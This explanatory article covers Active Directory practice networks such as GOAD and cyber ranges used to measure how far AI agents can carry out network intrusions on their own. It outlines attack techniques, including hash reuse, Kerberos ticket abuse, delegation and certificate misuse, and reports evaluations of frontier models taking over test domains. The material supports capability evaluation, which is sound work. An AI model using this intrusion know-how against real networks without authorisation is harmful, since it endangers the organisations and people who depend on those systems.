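# Cyber Ranges and Active Directory Test Networks for Measuring Autonomous Attack Capability in AI Systems

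## Windows domains, practice networks and the task given to an AI agent

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people practise or test attack and defence. Many imitate a company's internal network. For example, Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a public, deliberately vulnerable Windows network that the security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains so that human testers can practise intrusion. Researchers now also use these networks to measure how far AI agents can carry an attack without human help. An agent here is a language model together with its harness, the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Understanding the results requires knowing how a Windows network controls access.

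### Active Directory and the domain controller

Active Directory (AD) is Microsoft's system for managing the users, computers and permissions of an organisation's Windows network. When someone logs in, AD checks their identity and determines which files, servers and applications the account may use. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, calls AD the most widely used system of its kind in corporate networks worldwide.

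The basic unit of Active Directory is the domain, a group of users and computers that an organisation manages together under one database. A small firm may have a single domain, while a large one may have one for each region or subsidiary. A forest is one or more domains that share a common configuration. A domain or forest can trust another, which means it accepts the other's logins. If a company's Oslo domain trusts its Lyon domain, an employee in Lyon can open a folder on a server in Oslo, provided the folder's permissions allow it. Within a forest, Active Directory creates these trusts automatically, and they run in both directions.

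Microsoft treats the forest, not the domain, as the security boundary. An administrator of one domain nominally has no rights in another, but a malicious administrator can use nonstandard tools to gain full access to any other domain in the forest, according to Microsoft's *What Are Domains and Forests?*. Two captured domains in the same forest should therefore not be counted as independent successes in a test.

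The domain controller is the server that holds a domain's accounts and checks logins. Whoever controls it controls the domain, because its database contains, for every account, a stored form of the password that an intruder can crack or in many cases use directly. The intruder can then act as any employee, including administrators, create new administrator accounts, and change the settings that every computer in the domain takes from the controller. Nearly every machine has to be able to reach the controller, so it is also a good base for spreading malicious software. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller was the main machine from which the ransomware spread. The post promotes Microsoft's own product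 and does not state how many attacks the company counted.

### Secrets that outlast the login

Office workers type a password once in the morning and then open files and applications all day. To allow this, Windows has to keep stand-ins for the password, and intruders look for them.

A password hash is the result of putting a password through a one-way function. Nobody can run the function backwards, but an attacker can hash one guess after another and compare the results with the stolen hash. Under NTLM, an older Microsoft login protocol, an attacker with the hash doesn't need to guess the password, because the protocol accepts the hash itself as proof of identity. A long random password protects no better than a short one against this attack, and the stolen hash works until the user changes the password.

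Kerberos, the newer protocol, uses tickets. The domain controller checks the user at login and issues a ticket, which the user's machine later presents to obtain further tickets for particular servers. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos authentication overview*, a machine can obtain credentials for a server once and reuse them for the rest of the login session. An attacker who steals a copy of a ticket can also reuse it until it expires.

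Each machine where a user has an open session holds that user's hashes and tickets in memory. According to Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*, desktop logins, remote logins, running services and scheduled tasks all create such sessions. An intruder with full control of the machine can read these secrets just as the operating system can. A server's value to an attacker therefore depends a good deal on who has logged in there. Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) highlights the danger that the memory may hold a domain administrator's credentials as well as the current user's.

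Microsoft has been making this kind of attack harder. Credential Guard, which isolates hashes and tickets from the rest of the operating system, is on by default from Windows 11 version 22H2 and Windows Server 2025, on machines that meet the licence and hardware requirements. It does not protect the Active Directory database on the domain controller, according to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*. Microsoft has also deprecated NTLM and plans to block its use over the network in the next major release of Windows Server unless an administrator turns it back on, according to mariam_gewida's post on a Microsoft blog, *Advancing Windows security* (2026). Older networks and practice networks lag behind these changes. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested an AI agent on GOAD with servers running Windows Server 2016 and 2019, which predate both defaults. Success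 there is therefore better evidence of how an agent would perform on an ageing network than on a newly installed one.

Nothing described so far requires a programming error that the vendor could fix with an update. In an analysis of the ransomware trade, Microsoft writes that attackers most commonly exploit careless handling of credentials and outdated or mistaken configurations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe 17 common techniques against Active Directory, many of which misuse ordinary functions. In one, any user can ask the controller for a ticket to a service. The controller encrypts the ticket with the hash of the service account's password, so the user can try to guess the password offline. The controller is working as designed, and the log entry looks like one for a legitimate request.

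The agencies also note that every ordinary account has enough permission to search for such weaknesses, and that intruders sometimes come to understand a network better than its owner does. Attacks on software errors are less dependable. Happe and Cito point out that they often fail, and that a failed attempt may crash the target. Neither Microsoft nor the agencies publish counts of techniques here, so the claim that misconfigurations and stolen credentials dominate is based on their investigators' reported observations.

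### Four steps to a domain

Take an invented company with one domain. An intruder has a computer on the office network and no account.

A trainee has chosen a very common password, and the intruder guesses it. The trainee's account has very few privileges, but it belongs to the domain, so the intruder can use it to look through the directory and open the folders that all staff can read.

One of those folders contains an old maintenance file with the name and password of an account that administers a file server. The weak account has permission to read this file, so an attacker who controls that account can use the password to take control of the server.

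A domain administrator in the IT department has left a session open on that server, so her hash and tickets are in its memory. Reading them requires administrative rights over the server, which the trainee's account did not have.

With her credentials the intruder logs in to the domain controller and has the domain.

This is an attack chain, a sequence in which each successful step provides the access or information needed for the next. Lateral movement is the use of access to one machine or account to reach another in the same network, as the intruder does after the second step. The attack involves no programming error, and the company could have stopped it at several points, for example by barring domain administrators from logging in to ordinary servers.

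The chance of failure grows with each step in a chain. If an agent succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, with no alternative route and no retries, it will finish the chain about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Having several routes through the network can raise that figure. Even so, if the agent fails at the file in the shared folder, the test does not show what it could have done on the server.

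Real intrusions can follow a similar course. Microsoft describes an attack on a manufacturer in which the intruders probably entered through the remote-access system and tried to collect secrets from many machines at once. Once they had a domain administrator's credentials, they immediately connected to a domain controller. From there they mapped the network, tried to weaken the antivirus software through the domain's policy settings, created two new administrator accounts and attempted to encrypt machines across the network. Microsoft says its software blocked the encryption.

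### From a hidden string to a network

Test environments differ in how much of such a chain they contain. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Marking is simple because the string is either right or wrong. A single vulnerable machine requires somewhat more, since the player has to find a way in and then usually work up from ordinary user to administrator. The exercise ends there because there are no other machines to attack. A flag may mark success here too, so the two formats overlap. Happe and Cito's earlier prototype worked on one Linux machine at a time.

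In a practice network such as GOAD, several machines share accounts and trusts, so a password from one may open another. Scripted users also produce background activity that certain attacks depend on. The last two steps of the invented example need at least this kind of environment.

Practice networks and cyber ranges overlap, but the ranges that researchers build for AI agents tend to be larger and to reveal less to the agent. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal machines in all. The ranges restrict connections so that an agent has to pass through one machine to reach the next, and they mix harmless services with vulnerable ones. Some also contain decoys and defensive software. In The Last Ones, a private range of the UK AI Security Institute, the task is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Liu and colleagues argue that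 public benchmarks mostly test separate skills and lose the structure of a whole intrusion. They are promoting their own benchmark, but the criticism seems fair, because an agent could pass a separate test for each of the four steps and still, in a real network, forget a password it had found an hour earlier or fail to work out which server the password opened.

### Assumed breach

Tests of AI agents are modelled on penetration testing, in which companies pay testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. Happe and Cito distinguish several kinds of engagement by breadth, depth and noise. A vulnerability scan checks for a long list of known problems, often on a single system, and does not exploit them or try to avoid detection. A red team targets the company as a whole, often starting from outside by deceiving employees. It pursues one goal set by the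 customer and tries to stay unnoticed by defenders who do not know about the exercise.

An assumed breach test lies between them. The testers start with access to the internal network and try to become administrator of the domain or forest. The rationale is that someone will eventually get in, so testers can spend their paid hours on what happens next. They look for as many weaknesses as possible, but they also have to combine them into chains. How carefully they must avoid detection varies from test to test.

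Happe and Cito gave their agent an assumed breach test, in which it had a place on the network and a list of user names but no password. Other assumed breach tests can provide a working account at the start, which would skip the first step in the example of the invented company.

### What the agent does in a run

A run is one complete attempt by an agent, starting from a freshly reset network. Happe and Cito placed an attacker machine, a Linux computer with the usual security testing software, on the same virtual network as GOAD. The harness ran on a separate computer outside that network. It passed text to and from the models and sent their commands to the attacker machine. Two OpenAI models from 2024, both since superseded, shared the work.

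The run begins with a written scenario that gives the model the role of a professional tester, the range of network addresses it may attack, and a list of addresses that are off limits. The planning model, o1, then draws up a list of tasks and sub-tasks, which may at first contain little more than finding out which machines exist. It picks one task and passes it on with whatever the task requires, such as a password obtained earlier. The executing model, GPT-4o, turns the task into commands on the attacker machine, reads the output and issues more commands. When it has finished, the planner receives a summary and the full record, revises the list and picks the next task.

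Unlike a fixed script, an agent revises its plan as it works. In one recorded run, the agent captured a user's encrypted secret, but the password-guessing software rejected its format. The planner added a task to capture the secret again in a usable form. The agent then recovered the password and checked that it opened the account. Not every harness splits the work between two models, but agents of this kind share the cycle of command, output and new plan. The cycle continues until the agent reaches its goal or a limit, often a token budget, which caps how much text a model may process and produce in one run.

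"Autonomous" here means that no human selects, types or corrects a command during the run. Some earlier systems did not meet this standard. With PentestGPT, for example, the model proposed commands, and a human operator ran them and could correct mistakes.

The word "autonomous" may suggest more independence than these agents have. Happe and Cito note that humans always choose the target. They also configured the attacker machine, warned the models about common errors with particular tools, and supplied a list of user names in place of the research a real intruder would do on a company's staff. Some of the scenario's rules also restricted the agent. For instance, it could not try one password after another against live logins, which real attackers also avoid because it locks accounts and attracts attention. In their internal-network tasks, Liu and colleagues deliberately vary the help across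 three levels, all of which count as autonomous. An agent receives only the address of an entry point at the lowest level, a map of the network as well at the next, and the specific weaknesses with hints at the highest.

The largest omission from an assumed breach test is first entry. The agent starts inside the network, so it does not have to deceive an employee or break through a public website. How much this matters depends on the type of attacker, since some ransomware groups buy access to networks from other criminals, according to Microsoft. The test can also end when the agent gains control of the domain, before the theft or encryption that a criminal would use that control to carry out.

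## How GOAD is built, reset and varied

Game of Active Directory began as a workplace tool. Its creator, a tester at Orange Cyberdefense, recalls in Help Net Security's *GOAD* that his team urgently needed a test lab when news broke of Zerologon, a flaw that let an intruder take over a domain controller. New colleagues also needed somewhere to train before their first internal assessments. The public repository dates from September 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

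According to Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD documentation*, GOAD is still meant for practice and gives testers a vulnerable network they don't have to design themselves. Its creator, Cyril Servières, maintains it mostly in his own time. He advises anyone who wants a challenge to pick another lab, because GOAD has so many weaknesses that it would be too easy.

That density suits teaching, since a learner who wants to try thirty techniques needs a network where all thirty work, but it is less realistic as a model of a typical company. Sunkavally (2025), in *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, writes that his employer Horizon3, which sells an automated testing product, sees misconfigurations like these in clients' networks all the time. That may well be true of each mistake separately, but it does not follow that clients have all of them at once on five machines.

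### Five servers and a few simulated users

sec.today's *Game Of Active Directory v2 releases* reproduces a description of GOAD with three machines in one domain, apparently the first version. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, by mayfly277 (Servières's pseudonym), explains that the second version added a child domain, a separate forest, linked databases and a certificate server. Version 3 keeps this arrangement.

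The network now has five Windows servers in three domains and two forests, with names from *Game of Thrones*. One forest contains a parent domain, "sevenkingdoms", and its child, "north". The parent has only a domain controller, while the child has a domain controller and a second server that runs a website and a database. The other forest has a single domain, "essos", with a domain controller and one other server. Three of the five machines are domain controllers and none are office computers, whereas a real company has far more ordinary machines for an intruder to search.

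*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes GOAD as a flat network, similar to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized firm. The attacker's machine can therefore contact every server directly, unlike in the ranges of Liu and colleagues.

To make more attacks possible, GOAD runs scripts that imitate several users through periodic network activity. Happe and Cito point out that common interception attacks depend on this activity, and that attackers often use them to gain a first foothold. For example, when the network cannot resolve a server's name, older Windows protocols let a computer send the query to other machines on the local network, and an attacker there can answer falsely. The computer then tries to log in to the attacker's machine, which gives the attacker data for guessing the user's password.

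Nothing arrives until a simulated user does something, so an agent has to start listening and then wait or work on another task. Happe and Cito's harness, however, stopped every command after ten minutes, partly to prevent listening programs from stalling the run. The agent would probably have missed a simulated user who acted only once an hour.

### The planted weaknesses

The list of techniques mayfly277 published with version 2 has about thirty entries and ends in an ellipsis. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) sorts the attacks into 14 categories to test a harness he appears to have built himself. Anyone who reports the share of techniques an agent found therefore has to say which list they used. Seven families of techniques are enough to explain what an agent has to be able to do in the network.

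The simplest flaws in GOAD are weak and exposed passwords. Some accounts have passwords that are easy to guess, one has its password in a description field that other users can read, and some passwords work on more than one computer. These flaws mostly test attention and memory, because an agent has to notice a password in a long listing and think of trying it elsewhere.

Weak Kerberos settings let an attacker obtain encrypted material and guess the password offline. The service tickets described earlier are one source of such material. Another is GOAD's accounts with a disabled security check. Normally the domain controller requires proof that a user knows the password before it replies, but an administrator has switched this requirement off for these accounts. The controller therefore replies to anyone who supplies the user name, and it encrypts part of the reply with a key derived from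 the password. The agent has to recognise the encrypted material, run the guessing software correctly and confirm the result. The secret that Happe and Cito's agent had to capture twice came from such an account.

Excessive permissions are harder to exploit because each one may look harmless. Every user, group and computer in Active Directory has a list of accounts that may change it. In GOAD, some ordinary users can reset a colleague's password or change the colleague's permissions, and that colleague may have rights over someone else. An agent has to plan a route from the account it holds to a valuable one, through accounts that have little value in themselves.

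Delegation lets one server access another on a user's behalf, for example when a web application fetches the user's files. If an administrator grants this right too broadly, whoever controls the first server can pose as other users, including administrators. To exploit this misconfiguration, an agent has to understand how Kerberos passes an identity between machines and carry out several operations in the right order.

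Certificate services issue digital certificates that a user can present instead of a password. GOAD's certificate server has badly written rules, some of which let an ordinary user request a certificate in someone else's name. mayfly277 considers this server one of the biggest improvements in version 2. It tests specialised knowledge, since an agent that only looks for passwords and open folders will overlook it.

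The linked databases are on two servers in different forests. A user of one database can send a request through it to the other, where the request may run with higher rights. The agent has to recognize that an application can provide a route between forests that ordinary Windows logins do not.

Trusts are the last family. A child domain's administrator can take over the parent without any planted mistake, because the two share a forest. Forests normally filter out claims of privilege from outside, but dos Santos notes that GOAD partly disables this filter between its two forests. An agent that has captured one domain must realise that the task continues and work out which of its new privileges work in other domains.

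Some routes fall outside these families. The website accepts a malicious upload, and several entries on mayfly277's list, including Zerologon, are programming errors in Windows. Windows updates fix these errors, so whether a copy of GOAD contains them depends on the age of its Windows images.

According to dos Santos, taking over a whole forest usually means combining three to seven techniques. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, as in the invented company example, it completes a three-step chain about 51% of the time and a seven-step chain about 21% of the time.

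### Building, checking and resetting the network

GOAD's servers use Microsoft's free evaluation licences, which expire after 180 days. In a 2026 replication report on their earlier study, Happe and Cito explain that the maintainers therefore cannot offer ready-made copies of the machines. The maintainers provide instructions instead, and every research group builds its own network from them.

A program first reads the recipe and creates five virtual machines, either on a local computer or with a cloud provider. A second program then connects to the machines and follows a script to set up the domains, create the users and introduce the weaknesses. If errors occur, mayfly277 advises running the script again until it finishes without a failure.

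An installation script can finish without errors and still leave out a planted weakness. Sunkavally found that a misconfiguration meant to allow anonymous access to one domain controller was missing after installation and appeared only after he restarted the machine. An agent that looked for this weakness before the restart would have failed regardless of its ability. After installation, dos Santos used a checklist to confirm that each planted weakness was active, which is a better safeguard than relying on the absence of errors.

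Installation can also leave behind secrets that nobody meant to plant. In *Dracarys*, which covers a related lab, M4yFly (another pseudonym of Servières) tells users to disable the account the installer used and restart every machine so that no unintended secrets remain in storage. A checklist of planted weaknesses would not reveal these secrets, and an agent that found one could reach the goal by a route that does not exist in other copies.

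Once the network is in order, the tester can take a snapshot, a saved state of all the machines, and restore it between runs, as dos Santos did. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding GOAD after each run, because their agent's actions are invasive and destructive. Without a reset, the runs are not independent attempts at the same task. The next run may be harder because a server has crashed or an account is locked, or easier because the previous agent has already changed a password or a permission.

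Happe and Cito report that installing GOAD takes two to three hours, and Sunkavally gives the same range for Amazon's cloud. The five servers used 20 GB of memory and 103 GB of disk. Including the attacker's machine, the replication report puts the minimum at 48 GB of memory and roughly 190 GB of disk, and recommends about 64 GB of memory. A laboratory can afford this hardware, but reinstalling GOAD before every run would be slow. Happe and Cito tested five model configurations with six runs each, and each run lasted up to two hours. Thirty installations would take 60 to 90 hours, while the runs themselves took at most 60. Restoring snapshots avoids most of the installation time. Happe and Cito also publish the logs of their runs, so others can study the agents' behaviour without building the network.

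The recipe can go out of date. When Happe and Cito built their network, Microsoft no longer offered a graphical database tool that the recipe tried to install, so they had to delete that step. Losing an administration tool probably makes little difference to an attacker, since the databases are still there, but a component that an attack needs could also become unavailable. Happe and Cito name the exact revision of GOAD that they used, so others can run the same instructions, but they may not get the same files, because the instructions download them from other companies' servers.

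Finally, whoever runs GOAD has to isolate the network. Orange Cyberdefense warns users not to expose GOAD to the internet. In Happe and Cito's set-up, the attacker's machine has a second network connection for downloading updates. They suggest switching it off so that the agent's commands cannot reach outside systems.

### Ways to vary the network

The simplest way to get a different network is to install another lab from the same family. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory* lists several labs, including GOAD-Light with three machines and MINILAB with two. GOAD-Light has one forest with two domains. In the full network, only the parent and child domains share a forest, so GOAD-Light must leave out the second forest, along with the trust between forests, the database link and the certificate server. The rest of the task stays much the same, but capturing "every domain" in GOAD-Light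 means capturing two domains in one forest, and doesn't test the types of attack that depend on the missing components.

Ninja Hacker Academy and Dracarys share only their author and installation method with GOAD. According to Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, Ninja Hacker Academy has up-to-date machines with Microsoft's Defender antivirus switched on. Dracarys has two Windows Server 2025 machines and one Linux machine, and M4yFly describes it as a training challenge, in contrast to GOAD's "maximum of vulns". If an agent does worse on Dracarys than on GOAD, the cause could be newer Windows defaults, fewer attack routes or a network it has never read about, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

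Changing only the names and passwords is a much cleaner experiment, because it removes details that a model might recognise from public walkthroughs but keeps the machines, permissions and routes the same. The difference between a model's scores on the original and changed networks then estimates how much recognition helped. However, Happe and Cito let their agent guess passwords offline from a well-known list of common ones. If a new password is not on that list, the change closes a route and makes the network harder for every agent, whether or not it had read the solutions.

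Some test environments change such details automatically. *VAST* (2026), a set of multi-step exercises for testing attack agents, draws new identifiers and tokens at each reset. The fields and their ranges differ from server to server, and the paper does not give the total number of possible configurations, so it is hard to judge how often an agent would see the same combination again.

Sunkavally removed some of GOAD's weaknesses by installing current Windows patches, which eliminated Zerologon and similar vulnerabilities, but kept its topology and misconfigurations. He ran the network on Amazon's cloud, which disables the older protocols needed for interception attacks that give false answers to name requests. Testing an agent on this network shows how it performs without the easiest attacks.

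Adding routes to a network can raise an agent's success rate considerably, even if the agent is no more skilled. An agent that completes a particular chain 41% of the time would complete at least one of two such chains about 65% of the time, and at least one of three about 79% of the time, if it has time to try them all and its success on each is independent. Real chains often share steps, so the true effect is smaller, but part of an agent's success rate on GOAD still comes from the number of routes available.

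Adding defences to GOAD leaves its weaknesses in place but makes them riskier or harder to exploit. The default installation runs Defender on four of the five servers, and Sunkavally turned it on for the fifth. Palmer and Chen of the software company Elastic connect GOAD to a security monitoring system. Tests can then measure evasion as well as attack, provided that a person or program acts on the alerts.

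A more ambitious approach is to generate the whole network. Dreadnode, a security company, generates synthetic Active Directory networks with up to 50,000 users and 10,000 machines, as described in its *Manifests*. The same settings and starting number always produce the same network, while a new starting number produces a different one of the same size. ADSynthesizer's *Construct Active Directory graphs based on design principles and guidelines* describes a generator that lets the user set the probability of various misconfigurations. Both generators produce a graph, which maps accounts, machines and the permissions that connect them. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat. On Dreadnode's platform, however, attackers can only choose actions from a fixed catalogue, so the test leaves out many of the problems that real tools and servers cause.

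*LudusHound* (David, 2025) builds a test network from a real organisation's data. It takes a map made with BloodHound, a program security teams often use to chart the permissions in a company's Active Directory, and creates working virtual machines with the same users, groups, trusts and logged-in sessions. It can also rebuild only a single attack path from the map. The result should resemble a company's actual habits more closely than a lab designed for teaching. At the time of David's post, the tool did not reproduce certificate services, so it lacked one of GOAD's seven families.

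### Checking that a variant is solvable

A generated network may be impossible to solve, and an agent's failure on it looks the same as a failure of skill. A variant is solvable if at least one attack chain leads from the starting point to the goal. Existing generators vary widely in how rigorously they check this.

Some network generators use rules to make sure an attacker can succeed. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training attack programs, guarantees that each section of a network has at least one machine with a service an attacker can use to get in. Every target machine also has a service and a process through which the attacker can gain full control. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) places objectives, and the keys they require, only where an attacker can reach them. Such rules guarantee a solution in simulation. On virtual machines, the guarantee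 holds only if every weakness has a working exploit and no exploit disables a machine or a connection along the way.

*Incalmo* (2025) presents a benchmark of 30 generated networks that imitate small companies. Each network has two to four sections of 7 to 15 machines each, and 30% of the internal machines are goals. The generator lays out a path to every goal and puts a software flaw or a misconfiguration at each step. A separate program then checks that the paths are valid.

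*RangeFactory* (2026) suggests that a check on paper can pass many networks that fail in practice. Its generator rejected 21,949 proposals because their parts did not fit together, and kept 1,840 networks that looked solvable, in which an attacker has to take three machines in succession. When the researchers deployed and attacked all 1,840, the attack reached the end in 1,148 (62.4%) and failed in the other 692. Some of those 692 may still be solvable by a different attack. A collection that contains only networks one procedure can finish will also tend to favour agents that work in a similar way.

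These four projects deal mainly with vulnerable software and generic services. For Active Directory, searching the graph can confirm that a route of permissions exists, but *RangeFactory*'s failures suggest that this check is not enough. David reports that LudusHound deployments occasionally run into errors that a second attempt usually fixes, and that he may not have tested every combination of permissions. A thorough check of a generated domain would search for a route, build the machines, carry out the attack and then reset everything before the first agent starts. None of the generators described here does all of that for a Windows domain.

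### One name, several networks

This variation makes "tested on GOAD" an imprecise description, even when nobody deliberately changed the network. Three published set-ups show the range of variation.

| Source | Version | Windows | Hosting | Attacker's starting point | Changes described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito | 3, exact revision given | Server 2016 and 2019 | VMware, own computer | List of user names, no password | Database tool removed |
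| dos Santos | 2 | Server 2019 on all five | VirtualBox, own computer | Ordinary account with password | None |
| Sunkavally | 3 | Server 2019, latest patches | Amazon's cloud | Machine on the network | Defender on all five; no false answers to name requests |

dos Santos's agents began with a working account, so they could skip the search for a first password that occupied Happe and Cito's agent. They also had up to eight hours per run instead of two. A comparison of the two studies' success rates would mix these advantages with any difference between the models.

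Papers do not always make clear which network the researchers used. Happe and Cito's earlier paper describes one forest with three domains, but the maintainers' network has two forests, so this is probably a slip in the wording. Dos Santos prints a configuration file that lists the server "winterfell" as the domain controller of the parent domain, whereas mayfly277 and Sunkavally both place it in the child domain. He may have mislabelled the machine or built the network differently. *PentestJudge* (2025) describes a "privately-hosted" GOAD with five target machines in multiple domains, which would fit any copy from version 2 onwards.

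The name GOAD no longer refers to a single build. The entry for the main lab in Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* offers a separate blueprint, "based on GOAD", with its own version numbers. Researchers could truthfully report that they had tested GOAD whether they followed that guide or used Orange Cyberdefense's installer.

To make two results comparable, researchers need to publish the exact revision of the recipe, every change they made to it, and the version and patch date of Windows on each server. They also need to name the hosting platform, since it can remove a whole group of attacks, as Amazon's did for Sunkavally. Finally, they need to report the simulated users' activity, the agent's starting information, its internet access, the time limit and the method of reset.

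The most useful addition would be a list of the weaknesses the researchers confirmed were working just before the first run. Happe and Cito consider GOAD's published diagrams unsuitable as a fixed baseline because the maintainers keep adding weaknesses and the diagrams do not show every route. A confirmed list would at least let readers tell whether an agent missed a weakness or never had the chance to find it.

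## Three views of what a successful attack on a test network shows

People disagree about what it shows when an agent takes over a test network. Researchers who use live networks say these are more realistic tests than separate puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats completing a range as a lower bound on what the agent can do. Sceptics answer that the network is vulnerable by design and has no defenders, so taking it over is weak evidence that the agent could take over a real company's network.

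### The case for live networks

Happe and Cito chose GOAD because they distrust synthetic benchmarks, simplified environments that they think fail to capture how a real network behaves from moment to moment. They take this concern from Sommer and Paxson's work on machine learning for intrusion detection.

Among other things, such benchmarks lose the penalty for careless guessing. Many companies lock an account after a few failed logins. A model that proposes a password that is right except for an extra exclamation mark has nearly solved a puzzle, but on a real network the login fails and may lock the account. If the designers switch lockouts off to keep the test running, an agent can guess any number of times.

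A benchmark that gives credit for choosing the right exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) also leaves out the risk that the exploit will fail or crash the target, and the consequences of a crash. For example, if the crashed server held an administrator's open session, the agent has lost a route it might have needed later.

Some attacks on GOAD require the agent to wait for a user to do something. A benchmark in which nothing happens until the agent acts cannot test that ability.

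These are good reasons to prefer running machines, but a live network adds realism only where the rules and the harness let the agent encounter it. Happe and Cito's experiment captured only part of the realism they argue for. Their rules forbade repeated guesses at live logins, so the experiment barely tested the lockout problem, and their ten-minute limit on commands hindered attacks that require waiting.

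Such runs are also hard to score as pass or fail. Happe and Cito had three security experts read the logs and record which accounts the agent had compromised and which promising leads it had found but then ignored.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model, AISI argues that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and sections of a network, and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

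Liu and colleagues object that many existing tests of movement inside a network use small networks with a fixed attack path. They also want ranges to be open, so that more researchers can notice new attack skills early. In their tests, agents found flaws outside the benchmark's list of targets, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The agents could find that flaw because the tests used real software, but a scoring scheme limited to planned answers would not have counted it.

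A failure on a long attack chain is hard to interpret. In AISI's first evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacking industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI later reported that the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A separate task on the industrial equipment would have tested that skill directly. Capture-the-flag tasks therefore remain useful for identifying which skill an agent lacks, even if they cannot show whether it can combine the skills it has.

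### The lower-bound argument

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. AISI inferred from this that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks without human help, once it had access to them. These qualifications match the conditions of the test, in which the network was small, had planted weaknesses and was not monitored, and the model started inside it.

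The inference relies on success being stronger evidence than failure. A completed run proves that the agent can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failed run may only mean that it needed more time or better tools. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Performance was still improving at the cap, so the institute expects that a larger budget would have produced better results.

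Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. They do show that the model can complete the range, which matters more for some purposes. If the true rate were 30% and an attacker could make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A criminal with many similar targets could also move on to the next one after a failure.

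A successful attack sets a lower bound on what the model can do in the test, but not on how often real attacks would succeed. A bigger budget or a better harness would push the real success rate above the test score, while stronger defences would push it below. Nobody has measured both effects together. The bound also depends on which form of the model an attacker can obtain. AISI disabled the safeguards against misuse for its later tests of two OpenAI models, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the same models to do.

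A trend across models is more informative than a single success. If several models attempt the same range with the same budget and harness, the lack of defenders helps them all equally. It may explain why every model scores higher than it would in a real company, but not why a newer model gets further than an older one. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress cites the institute's assessment that AI capabilities in cyber offence double every four months, twice the pace it had recorded some months earlier.

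Policymakers can use such evidence without predicting any particular attack. After the result on The Last Ones, the UK government published an open letter from two ministers asking company boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority. A board can decide that its staff should install updates promptly without knowing whether an attack would succeed 7% or 65% of the time. That advice was sound before any AI model completed a range, but the test results affect how quickly a company should act on it.

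The timing of a warning also matters, because companies can plan around an estimated date even if it is wrong by a few months. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match the two OpenAI models' attack capabilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open-weight releases trail the leading models by four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

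But a trend is a poor guide to when a model will solve a particular test. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security. The institute had better data than almost anyone and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but two did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

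### The sceptical argument

*AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) responds to AISI's result on The Last Ones. Bowley accepts that Claude Mythos Preview's improvement is real but calls it incremental, and writes that the abilities behind it had been developing at several laboratories for over a year. He also notes that the model was already inside a network with no active monitoring or defensive tools. His argument, published on his own blog, rests on AISI's published description of the test, which anyone can check.

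The full sceptical argument combines his points with doubts about planted weaknesses and public solutions. A practice network always has a route through it because its designers put one there. An agent that fails can keep looking because there must be a weakness somewhere, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a network with no usable route. GOAD is an extreme case because it has so many weaknesses on five machines.

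A result from source code review supports this doubt. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms when it examined curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Finding flaws in source code is a different task from moving through a Windows network, but the case shows that a capable model may find much less where others have already searched thoroughly.

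A real network can be easy to break into even though nobody designed it that way, because many organisations have not looked hard for weaknesses. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, argues that AI tools succeed by "living in the places we stopped looking a decade ago." He means forgotten firmware and routers whose makers have gone out of business, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*.

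Zero Energy challenges the objection about planted weaknesses more directly. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. It has three separate forests, and nobody deliberately left a route through them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the target domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time.

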